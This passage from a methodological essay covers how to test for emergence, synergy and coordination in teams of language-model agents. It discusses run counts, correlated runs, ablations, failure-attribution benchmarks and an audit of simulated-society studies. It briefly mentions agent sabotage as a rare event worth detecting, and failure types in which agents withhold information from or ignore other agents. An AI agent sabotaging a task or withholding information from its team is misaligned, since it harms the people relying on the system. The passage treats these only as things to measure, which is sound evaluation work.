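Personas seem to have helped Gemini and Qwen, but adding the instruction to think about others lowered success in three of the four models. These drops could be due to chance, because with roughly 100 groups per condition, differences below about 14 percentage points are often not significant. Still, the results give no good evidence that the instruction raises success in any of the models.

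Stable roles don't guarantee success either, because distinct roles help only if the agents' differences combine to reach the target. Agents differed significantly from one another in 86% of the plain Llama 8B groups and 64% of the plain Gemini groups, yet the Gemini groups succeeded more than five times as often. Most Llama 8B groups kept alternating between overshooting and undershooting the target.

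Qwen agents instead got stuck in reasoning loops. Some learned that 8 was too low and 9 too high, and kept rereading the instructions without considering that the other agents' guesses had changed. Others did consider the other agents but could not decide what to assume about them. Riedl reduced these loops by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once.

### Significant together but not apart

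The practical criterion gave a puzzling result with GPT-4.1. Only about 3.5% of the 600 groups (about 21) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% (30) we would expect if there were no effect. Yet the pooled p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, both overall and in each condition.

Chance alone would produce 21 or fewer about one time in twenty, so the shortfall is unremarkable in itself. But it is hard to explain how the pooled result can be so strong when there is no excess of low p-values.

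Riedl pooled the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all groups. If there is no effect, each group contributes 2 on average, so 600 groups should total about 1,200, with a standard deviation of 49. A pooled p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ requires a total of about 1,650. With 200 scrambled copies per group, the lowest p-value above zero is about 0.005, which contributes 10.6. Even if all 21 groups with p-values below 0.05 had this value and the others were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, the total would be only about 1,200.

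One explanation is that many groups had moderately low p-values, so the whole collection stood out even though hardly any single group did. If most of the other 579 lay between 0.1 and 0.5, for example, the total would be high enough. Riedl's corrected scores, which subtract a baseline (the median score of the scrambled copies) from the real score, fit this explanation. With straight-line trends removed, the median group was 0.07 above its baseline, although more than a quarter of groups were below theirs.

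A less interesting explanation is that some p-values were exactly zero, which happens if no scrambled copy scores as high as the real run and the software doesn't adjust for the limited number of copies. Since −2 ln 0 is infinite, a single zero would make the pooled result significant whatever the other 599 groups' p-values were. A histogram of the p-values would show which explanation is right.

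The share of p-values below 0.05 is a poor guide to the pooled p-value. For the Llama 8B groups, that share was 3.3%, almost the same as for GPT-4.1, but their pooled p-value was 1.

Even a widespread shift would not prove that the agents coordinated. Pooling 600 groups makes a small shared effect detectable, but a small shared error can produce the same result. If scrambling destroys something that every agent does on its own, all 600 real runs will tend to score slightly above their scrambled copies. The pooled result is therefore good evidence that the real runs differ from the scrambled ones, but weak evidence of why. It also doesn't show how many of the groups were emergent.

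### Short runs and small subsets

Estimates of information from short runs tend to be too high. Suppose we toss two unrelated coins together twice. There is a one in four chance that each coin lands once on heads and once on tails. One coin then appears to predict the other perfectly, and we would estimate 1 bit of mutual information when the true value is 0.

The error shrinks with more data and grows with the number of possible outcomes. By a standard approximation, with 20 rounds of data, the estimated information between one agent's high-or-low choice and a high-or-low team signal is too high by about 0.04 bits. For a pair of agents and their joint next choices, it is too high by about 0.32 bits, much of which can appear as synergy. The practical criterion errs in the other direction because it subtracts ten inflated terms, one for each agent, which lowers the score by about 0.36 bits.

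This is why Riedl mostly uses only two categories, adds half an observation to every possible combination and compares each score with the scores of scrambled copies. But the corrected score doesn't mean the same thing as the original. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues showed that a positive original score is sufficient for emergence. If a group scores −2.0 and its scrambled copies score −2.1, its corrected score is +0.1, but their result doesn't apply because its original score is negative.

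Some of Riedl's groups must have had strongly negative baselines. With two categories, an uncorrected score can't exceed 1 bit, but the highest corrected score was 4.9 bits, so the scrambled copies of that group must have had a median score of about −3.9 bits or lower. A large corrected score can reflect heavy redundancy in the copies more than synergy in the real run.

A full decomposition has 4 parts for two agents, 18 for three, 166 for four and more than 7.8 million for six, so researchers can't calculate it for a group of ten and look only at pairs and triplets instead. But testing pairs can miss synergy entirely, as the even-or-odd team in the earlier table shows. Taking the median can also hide synergy that only a few pairs have. If ten agents worked in five closely coordinated pairs and otherwise ignored one another, only 5 of the 45 possible pairs would show synergy, and the median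 would be zero.

### Should every claim of emergence rest on synergy?

Riedl and Rosas argue that claims of emergence in teams should be stated in terms of synergy. People call a team emergent because it outperforms its members, because its agents specialise or because nobody expected what it did, and these claims are hard to compare or refute. Synergy gives them a common, testable meaning. It also doesn't depend on how one scores performance, whereas the main objection to claims about sudden new abilities in larger models was that they did. Riedl and Rosas don't want to replace simpler measures, and they see the decomposition used to define synergy partly as a vocabulary for stating what those measures capture, even when nobody can calculate it in full.

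They acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which target to predict, how far ahead to predict it or which redundancy rule to use. Their reporting guidelines ask researchers to state and justify these choices, try alternatives and check their software on cases with known answers, such as the exclusive-or of two coin flips. They also warn that observing synergy in behaviour isn't enough to establish its cause, and that doing so requires an intervention.

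These standards are good for claims about synergy, but emergence need not involve synergy. In the naming game, every group of Llama-3.1 agents settled on the letter M, which is clearly a collective pattern produced by interaction. Because the outcome was the same in every run, its entropy is zero, so nothing can carry information about it and there can be no synergy. A stronger collective bias makes outcomes vary less, which leaves less for the test to detect. If the groups had sometimes settled on Q, the same method might have found some synergy.

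Riedl and Rosas could reply that researchers should choose a different target, such as the agents' choices in the early rounds, when both letters are still in use. That might reveal synergy, but the result would depend on which rounds the researcher examines. It seems better to treat synergy as evidence for one kind of emergence, in which members make different contributions that matter only in combination. A guessing group that reaches 55 may show this kind of emergence, but a group that agrees on one letter does not.

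For groups where synergy is a suitable measure, the most useful next step would be to repeat the emergence capacity test with a different redundancy rule. Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing at least two rules that can give different results. The two that Riedl used give the same wrong result for a pair of independent agents, so their agreement is not very reassuring. Other rules assign such a pair no redundancy and hence no synergy. If the GPT-4.1 groups still exceeded their baselines under one of those rules, it would be much harder to attribute the result to agents that merely repeat themselves.

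## How many runs does it take to detect a pattern?

The number of runs needed depends on how common the pattern is, how precisely one wants to know its frequency and whether the runs are independent. If the runs are independent and the pattern occurs in each with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True frequency | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
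|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

A developer who runs a team ten times will therefore usually miss a pattern that occurs in one run out of twenty. In the Destefanis and Aste study, the output of an eight-agent run cost roughly $4.30, so the output of 59 such runs would cost about $250.

If a pattern doesn't appear in ten runs, it could still occur in as many as 26% of runs, because a pattern that common is absent from all ten runs 5% of the time. After 100 runs without it, the upper limit falls to about 3%. The usual formula for the standard error doesn't work here because, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, it gives an error of zero when an agent never succeeds, even though the agent may be able to succeed.

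Estimating how often a pattern occurs takes more runs than spotting it. Seven occurrences in 10 runs are compatible with a true frequency anywhere from 35% to 93%, and 70 in 100 with one from 60% to 79%. Comparing two configurations takes even more runs. An 80% chance of detecting that a new prompt lowers a pattern's frequency from 70% to 50% requires roughly 90 runs with each prompt.

Small tests are still common. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, calculates that about fifty trials are needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 68% preference from an even split. Its first version has six trials for that test. With six, only a unanimous result would be significant, and an agent with a 68% preference would produce one about 10% of the time.

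Studies of benchmark scores recommend far fewer runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve coding-agent set-ups, running each ten times on 500 software repair tasks. Scores for the same set-up typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. With that much noise, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) recommend about five runs for comparing configurations. These recommendations suit measurements of average performance rather than searches for rare behaviour. If a pattern occurs in 5% of runs, there is about a 77% chance that five runs will all miss it.

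### When runs are not independent

Runs from one session can resemble one another because they share the state of the provider's systems. For example, a slow server may cause several runs in a row to time out. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, the way a server groups requests can also change the results, even at temperature 0.

The within-session correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between sessions. With m runs per session and n runs in total, the sample is worth about

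n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs. For two sessions of ten runs and a correlation of 0.3, this is 20/3.7, or about five. If none of the twenty runs shows a pattern, the upper limit on its frequency is then roughly 43%, not the 14% that twenty independent runs would give.

Adding runs to the same two sessions would help little, since even a thousand in each would be equivalent to fewer than seven independent runs. Spreading the runs over more sessions works better. Four sessions of five runs are equivalent to about nine independent runs, and ten sessions of two to about fifteen. To compare two configurations, one can alternate them within each session so that both face the same conditions.

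The value of 0.3 is only an example, and estimating the real value takes several sessions. It probably varies with the task, because Destefanis and Aste's teams differed between sessions much more on the shared specification than on the chain.

Repeating the same few tasks creates the same problem. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. On the seven chemicals with more than one statement, the weakest model failed in 30 of 70 runs. It failed all ten runs on three of these chemicals and none on the others, so the 70 runs gave little more information about new chemicals than seven runs, one per chemical, would have. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points for the average success rate on tasks of that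 kind. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value.

Rounds within a run need even more care. According to *CogArena*, trials in one session are less independent for agents than for people.

### Success in any run and in every run

To see whether an agent solves the same tasks each time, researchers compare the share of tasks it solves in at least one of k runs (pass@k) with the share it solves in all k (pass^k).

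*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) used 739 questions to test whether a deployed system for searching product documentation found the right page. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent planning problems such as routing and scheduling. The table compares these results with those of two coding agents studied by Bjarnason and colleagues.

| Study | Runs (k) | At least one | Average | Every run |
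|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 10 | 69.4% | 61.5% | 50.9% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral 2 | 5 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE | 5 | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| Li and colleagues, easy tasks | 3 | 56.3% | 39.6% | 21.9% |
| Li and colleagues, hard tasks | 3 | 32.4% | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Rows with different k are not directly comparable, because more runs raise the share with at least one success and lower the share with only successes.

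Results varied mostly between documentation questions, not between runs of the same question. Over ten runs, about half the questions always succeeded, 31% never did, and only 18.5% had mixed results, so most of the system's failures were predictable from the question. If every question had the same 61.5% chance of success, nearly all of them would succeed at least once in ten runs and fewer than 1% would succeed every time.

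Better models can be more consistent across runs without solving many new problems. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents tried to diagnose each computer system fault three times. Switching to a stronger model raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but it cut the share solved in some runs and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%.

The choice of measure depends on the purpose. The chance of at least one occurrence in k runs matters if a single act of sabotage would be unacceptable, but a developer who relies on a useful division of labour needs to know the chance that it forms in all k runs. Raising the observed frequency to the power k overestimates that chance on average, because it counts some runs more than once. For example, if a pattern occurs in seven of ten runs, 35 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only runs with the pattern.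 This gives a better estimate of 29% for three runs in a row, compared with 34% from 0.7³.

### Where runs diverge and which differences matter

Runs usually diverge almost at once. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs and found that, for one coding agent, half the pairs differed by the fifth token. At temperature 0, the median point of divergence was later, at the 56th token, but still very early. In one pair, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run then searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and succeeded.

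Small differences can grow because later steps build on earlier ones. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates that a step off the usual path makes the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same office task three times, resetting the software to the same state each time, and it scored 0, 0.21 and 0.68.

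Most differences between runs don't change the answer, though. In the documentation study, about three quarters of all pairs of runs gave equivalent answers. Among the rest, 44% first diverged in how they searched, most often in the number of searches they started with. Another 18% followed the same steps and diverged only in the final text. The first difference may not be the one that changed the answer. Testing this would require fixing the number of searches and rerunning the questions, which Gupta and colleagues have not done.

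Yagubyan found that when a model called much the same tools in the same order across ten runs of a task, 90% of its runs were correct, compared with 61% when the tools or their order varied more. Variation in the details the model filled in, such as search terms, had no clear relation to success. Variation in the tools or their order is therefore a useful warning sign, but an unclear task could cause both the variation and the failures. Yagubyan also found that 60% of differences began in the first two steps, which is not very surprising because the tasks took only about two or three tool calls on average.

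### What a team adds

Most of this evidence comes from single agents, but a team's runs can diverge in more ways, including in the order messages arrive. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of an unusual first move, at least one such move occurs in 34% of runs with four agents and 81% of runs with sixteen. *CodeTeam* (2026) warns that workflows with several agents can amplify variation for similar reasons.

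Interaction can also cancel out variation. Large groups in the naming game were more predictable than small ones, and a majority vote of the three models that read hazard statements failed in one of 70 runs on the harder chemicals, though the best model alone failed in none. So one can't infer how many runs a team needs from how much its members vary.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026), a team of agents that suggests diagnoses for rare diseases, provides a direct measure of how much a team's results vary by chance. Its developers removed one agent at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. All the agents they removed act after the diagnoses have been ranked, so removing them could not affect the ranking. The share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by up to 2.5 percentage points. Someone who didn't know the order of the steps might have attributed these changes to the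 missing agents.

When the agents are identical, the number of runs needed also depends on how the researcher defines the pattern. Suppose a single agent joins the parts of the expense program in 70% of runs, and each of the four agents is equally likely to be the one that does it. Agent C then does it in only 17.5% of runs, so a researcher who tracks agents by name needs many more runs to notice the same division of labour.

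### Testing for change in linked runs

A running-sum chart makes it easier to see gradual or sudden changes in a pattern across linked runs. It plots a running total, in run order, of how far each result is above or below the average of all runs. The table gives these totals for two imaginary chains of eight runs, where each result is the number of times agents overwrote one another's files.

| Run | Chain with a jump | Running sum | Chain with a steady rise | Running sum |
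|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 5 | −4 | 2 | −6 |
| 3 | 4 | −6 | 3 | −7.5 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 | 4 | −8 |
| 5 | 7 | −7 | 5 | −7.5 |
| 6 | 9 | −4 | 6 | −6 |
| 7 | 8 | −2 | 7 | −3.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The sum falls while results are below average and rises while they are above it. It is lowest after run 4, so that is the most likely place for a jump.

Shuffling the order of the runs many times and recalculating the sum each time shows how often chance would produce such a low point. Here the probability can be calculated exactly, without shuffling. The sum moves 8 away from zero only if the four lowest results all come first or all come last, which happens in 2 of the 70 possible arrangements of low and high results, or 2.9%.

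Both chains give 2.9%, so this test can show that the order matters but can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. The shape of the chart can help, because a jump tends to produce a sharp corner and a steady rise a rounded bowl. One can also compare how well a step and a straight line fit the results. For the chain with a jump, the squared errors add up to 4 with a step and 8.5 with a line. For the steady rise, they add up to 10 with a step and 0 with a line.

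Shuffling the runs assumes that they would be interchangeable if there were no trend. But linked runs can resemble their neighbours without any lasting trend, as when a team repeats a method for a while because its latest notes mention it. A low p-value may then show only that the runs are linked. Repeating the whole chain is a stronger test. If the number of overwritten files rises in each of six separate chains, chance is an unlikely explanation, because six chains without a trend would all move in the same direction only about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for three chains.

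Three chains can be enough if the effect is large. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) tested a team that revises its way of working after reflecting on earlier runs, and repeated the entire process three times from scratch. The resulting teams solved an average of 53.1% of a set of coding tasks (standard deviation 1.6 points), compared with 42.7% for a team that did not revise itself.

### Searching through many measures

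Searches for emergent patterns are especially prone to false alarms because researchers often don't know in advance what to look for. A team's log can yield dozens of measures, such as the number of messages, the share of broadcasts or who writes first. If a researcher compares two configurations on 20 independent measures and none really differs, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

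The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes 0.0025 for 20 measures. Yagubyan used it for five main hypotheses. The Holm method, which *CodeTeam* used, is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two results are significant under Holm, but only the first is significant under Bonferroni.

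Stricter thresholds require more runs. In the calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent at a threshold of 0.05 but 20 at 0.001. It therefore helps to choose a few measures before collecting data. Researchers should also fix the number of runs in advance, since someone who tests after every ten runs and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false alarm within five tests.

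A researcher can't correct for the number of patterns they considered while reading transcripts if nobody knows that number. Suppose they considered 100 independent patterns, each with a true frequency of 10%. The chance that at least one appears in four or more of the first ten runs is about 72%, and the researcher might then report its frequency as 40%. To avoid this error, the researcher can treat those ten runs as exploration, write down exactly what counts as the pattern, and count it in new runs, preferably from another session. In ten new runs, the pattern would appear once on average, and the chance of seeing it four or more times would be only 1.3%.

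## How can a pattern be traced to its cause and told from an artefact?

Copies of one model often act alike because they share weights, even if they have never exchanged a message. If ten of them choose the same plan, an observer can easily mistake this for a convention. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulated societies, lists this artificial agreement among six common flaws. To test for it, a researcher has to find out what the same agents would have done without communicating.

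### The separate-agents baseline

The separate-agents baseline has to use the same models, prompts and task as the team. Suppose all four agents in the expense team store dates in the same format in 83 of 100 runs. If a lone agent picks that format 95% of the time, four lone agents would all pick it about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so interaction is hardly needed to explain the team's result. If a lone agent picks it only 60% of the time, four would all pick it about 13% of the time, so the team's agents probably influenced one another or reacted to something they all saw.

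This calculation treats the agents as interchangeable. If their prompts or positions differ, one can build artificial teams by combining agent A's output from one solo run with agent B's from another, and so on, then score them exactly like real teams. The artificial teams differ from the real ones only in that their agents did not interact.

A performance baseline also has to use the same amount of computation as the team. According to the review of earlier work in *ToMAS* (2026), keeping the best of several separate attempts by lone agents often matches or beats a team using the same amount of computation. But if the experimenter uses the hidden tests to pick the best attempt, the lone agents get help that the team didn't have.

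The first round of a team's log is sometimes enough to rule out an explanation. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) added behavioural rules to agents' prompts to see whether cooperation would spread from agent to agent. Some effects on contributions appeared in the first round, before the agents had seen what their partners did, so contagion could not have caused them.

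### Changing one thing and running the team again

If a pattern does depend on interaction, one can look for the part responsible by changing one feature and repeating the runs.

| Change | What it means if the pattern disappears | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a channel | The pattern needed information from that channel | The change may also alter the prompt or the available tools |
| Clear the memory | It needed a record of earlier events | The memory may also hold facts the task requires |
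| Swap one agent's model | It depended on that agent's tendencies | The new model may be better or worse at the whole task |
| Replace an agent with a fixed script | The others needed a partner that reacts | The script may do things no real agent would |
| Reshuffle partners | It depended on who had dealt with whom | New partners may bring the same habit with them |

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, show how to cut a channel cleanly. They gave four agents a short arithmetic task each and a shared store for saving values. The prompts presented the store as an aid for the agent's own work and didn't mention other agents. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 659838 (39), another had to add up those of 861298 (34), and both had to report the product of the two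 sums, 1,326. Neither was given the other's number.

With GPT-6 Astra and a shared store, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. The researchers then replaced the shared store with a private one for each agent. The agents used the private stores even more than the shared one, but no run succeeded. A second researcher, who had rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, got 47 successes with the shared store and none with private ones. Because the prompt and commands were the same in both versions, only the loss of sharing can explain the difference.

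Abrahamsson and colleagues also replaced the partner's contribution with a fixed value stored from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 agents then succeeded in 48 of 50 runs, up from none, and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents succeeded in all 50. In the original experiment, the two Gemini agents that needed each other had saved nothing in any of 100 runs. They could find and use a partner's result, but neither had saved one for the other.

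Swapping a model can also rule out a cause. When Keppo and colleagues gave one of two patient sellers a smaller model, the price hardly changed.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) combined several of these changes. Eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Circle and Square, spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and one of the other. Each agent then made a series of single decisions in which it could divide ten points between a member of each group or keep some for itself.

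Showing GPT-4.1 mini agents the group names without a record of the ten rounds raised their own group's advantage by 1.8 points. Adding the record raised it by another 3.8 points. The record's effect was nearly as large (3.5 points) when the candidates were strangers with the same group labels, so the favouritism did not depend on particular partners.

Chen then replaced the real record with invented ones. Favouritism nearly disappeared when the invented record showed agents treating both groups equally, and agents favoured the other group when the record showed their own group doing so. This held for all fifteen OpenAI models tested.

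GPT-6 Astra agents split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when the record came from real play, but they responded strongly to an invented record in which each group favoured itself. Their groups apparently stayed fair because they never produced a biased history, not because the agents would have ignored one. A scripted history can therefore reveal a tendency that ordinary runs would miss, but it doesn't show how often a real team would trigger it.

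### Causes that only work together

Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause that only has an effect in combination with another. Suppose a developer gives the expense team a new model and also starts keeping the team's notes file between runs. The notes contain the outdated rule about checking dates. The old model mostly ignored that rule, but the new one follows written rules closely. The failure rates in this table are invented.

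| | Notes emptied | Notes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 11% |
| New model | 12% | 46% |

If a developer starts with the old model and empty notes and tries each change separately, one change will raise the failure rate by two percentage points and the other by one, so the developer may conclude that both are safe. If the two effects added up, the team with both changes would fail in 13% of runs. It fails in 46%, so the interaction between the changes accounts for 33 points.

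There is therefore no single answer to how much of the problem the model causes. Going back to the old model removes 35 of the 46 points, and emptying the notes removes 34. These add up to more than the whole failure rate because either step alone breaks the combination of the new model and the existing notes.

Interactions take many runs to measure because the estimate combines the errors of all four cells. With 100 runs per cell, the standard error here is about 7 points, and the effect is clear. With ten runs per cell, it is about 23 points, and the developer could easily miss the effect.

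Abrahamsson and colleagues ran a test of this form. Their prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting", and they removed this instruction in half of the configurations. The table shows how many of 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra succeeded, with the second researcher's results in brackets.

| | Shared store | Private store |
|---|---|---|
| With the clause | 49 (47) | 0 (0) |
| Without the clause | 1 (0) | 0 (0) |

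The private column is unsurprising, because an agent with a private store could reach the answer only by guessing. The effect of the clause is more informative, because an ordinary instruction to be careful produced most of the coordination without mentioning sharing or other agents. All the agents that needed a partner's result looked in the store at their first step, when it was still empty, and the partner typically saved its result one step later. After that, 99 of 100 agents with the clause looked again, but none without it did. Agents without the clause also saved their own results less often.

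### Finding the agent and the step behind a failure

Developers often have only the log of a failed run and lack the resources to repeat the run hundreds of times. Failure attribution is the attempt to identify from the log which agent was responsible and at which step the run went wrong.

One can start by classifying the failure. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, sorts failures into 14 types, based on 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) explains that these types form three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Misalignment includes withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, according to *LumiMAS* (2025). In the systems behind MAST, the agents shared a workspace, but *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes further types that arise only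 when agents have private information or serve different people.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for testing whether language models can identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Of its 184 failed runs, 126 each come from a different team that an algorithm generated for one question, and the other 58 come from a single hand-built team. An error counts as decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several such errors, the earliest is the right answer. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

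The best accuracies in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, but no single method achieved both. GPT-4o named the agent most accurately when it was given the whole log at once, and the step most accurately when it evaluated one step at a time. Random guessing, averaged the same way, finds the right step 11.6% of the time.

The table compares these methods with newer results from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The models were not given the correct answer to the team's task.

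| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Step by step, Opus 5 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Influence graphs, Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

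In August 2026, the influence graphs beat the previous record of 51.6% for finding the right step in generated teams. But most of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5 raised the accuracy of the old step-by-step method by 27 points, and using influence graphs instead added another 13. For the hand-built team, the influence graphs found the right step in 17 of 58 runs, compared with 15 for the step-by-step method.

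Teams remain much harder to diagnose than single agents. From Who&When Pro, a newer and larger benchmark, *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) used only the 1,750 text-based team runs, because accuracy on single-agent runs is already close to its ceiling.

A near miss can still save a developer time. *DeFA* (2026) reports that one step-by-step judge found the exact step in 27.2% of Who&When runs and came within three steps in 60.9%. But the generated teams' runs have at most ten steps, and in a ten-step run, a guess of step 5 is within three steps of seven of the ten steps.

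Attribution scores need their own baseline because a method can score well without using the contents of the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that worked alone. A rule that always picked the last step matched the labelled step 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and the labels place such a failure where the agent stopped, usually at the end. The researchers replayed 596 failed runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. On confirmed cases, the last-step rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that uses position alone.

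### When the fault lies between agents

Some failures can't be traced to a single agent, even when the labels are accurate. Suppose agent A writes 3 April as 03/04, and agent B reads this as 4 March. The program would work if either agent changed its convention, so both steps are decisive. The rule that picks the earliest error then selects A's step only because A acted first, although neither agent broke an instruction. A two-by-two test would locate the fault, since the program works when both agents use the same date order and fails when they differ. The cause is the lack of a shared rule, as with the rounding rule that no coding agent was responsible for.

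The opposite problem occurs when two faults would each make the tests fail. The run still fails if only one is corrected, so neither is decisive by itself. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that failures in complex tasks often come from several errors that compound. It adds that annotators can't verify whether a correction would have helped, because they can't rerun the task from the corrected step.

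Zhang and colleagues' definition partly avoids this problem by allowing the actions after the corrected step to be corrected as well. But if this removes every later mistake, correcting the first one will always make the run succeed, however minor it was. The label may then identify the team's first mistake rather than the cause of its failure.

### What a time series can and cannot show

The order of events in a log can suggest who influenced whom. Lee and Park applied one test of this kind, a Granger causality test, to pricing agents. Agent A Granger-causes agent B if adding A's past to B's own past improves predictions of B's behaviour.

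Despite their name, these tests measure prediction. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of a barometer, which predicts the weather but does not cause it. Suppose agent A responds to each set of test results after one round and agent B after two. A's edits then predict B's, even if they never read each other's work. Adding the test results as a predictor removes the apparent link, but a researcher can do this only for common causes that appear in the log.

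A Granger test can also miss real influence. If A persuades B within a single round, there is no delay to detect. If B reacts only when A and C disagree, the past behaviour of A or C alone may not help predict what B does. Granger tests are therefore most useful for deciding which channel to cut first in new runs.

### An audit of simulated societies

Many published claims of emergence have not been tested in this way. The September 2026 version of the PIMMUR audit covers 576 studies from 350 papers that use language models to simulate human social behaviour. It checks each study against the six principles its name stands for. Its percentages exclude studies with too little information to judge.

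| Principle | Requirement | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a record of the past | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompts don't push agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
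| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people | 36.1% |

Of the studies, 91.1% broke at least one principle, and only 14 clearly met all six. To test for unawareness, the researchers showed each study's instructions to six recent models, which correctly identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in a pilot with older models. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models improve, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so part of the increase may come from the choice of papers.

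The result for minimal control is less certain because it depends on which model judges the studies. Gemini 3.7 Flash found steering in about 27% of the studies, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 72%. On a sample that people also judged, the models agreed with them only moderately.

The researchers also repeated five experiments with designs that follow the principles. They report that the original effects often vanished or reversed, but their detailed results are more mixed:

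- In an experiment on fake news, the share of agents that believed it fell from 56% to 33% without an instruction to show confirmation bias.
- In a game of telephone, messages lost their meaning faster without an instruction to pass them on as accurately as possible.
- Agents followed the herd less when they had to infer others' opinions from a discussion instead of reading a count of votes.
- In a growing social network, a few agents still gathered most of the friends, as in the original study.
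- In an experiment on friends and enemies, the share of balanced relationships fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

The last of these tested a theory that people feel pressure to take sides when two of their friends are enemies. A group of three counts as balanced if all are friends, all are enemies, or two friends share an enemy. The original design gave agents a list of all the relationships and asked whether their new opinion of each of the others would be positive or negative. In the new design, three agents talked to one another and had to work out who liked whom.

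If every relationship is mutual and equally likely to be friendly or hostile, five of the eight possible combinations are balanced, so chance alone would produce balance 62.5% of the time. The original design's 60.7% would then be no evidence that agents seek balance, and the new design's low figure would need explaining instead. A pattern in the transcripts may explain it. An agent with two friends who were enemies usually commented on the tension but kept both friendships.

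The researchers also tested the effect of each design change. Replacing the list with conversation had little effect by itself. The balanced share had fallen by 14 points once the agents also had distinct profiles, and by 26 once the researchers also hid the design's purpose. They attribute the whole difference to the agents' awareness of the theory. But if each version included the previous changes, as the totals suggest, hiding the purpose accounts for only about 12 of the 26 points.

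### How much applies to claims about agents themselves?

The audit is about claims that simulated agents behave like people. It states that its principles don't apply to studies concerned only with how a given group of machines behaves, but some of its criticisms are still relevant to them.

Minimal control matters for any claim of emergence, because a pattern that agents were prompted to produce isn't emergent. Interaction between agents matters too. If one agent reads an invented report that ten colleagues chose option A, its answer shows how it reacts to such a report, not how ten agents would influence one another.

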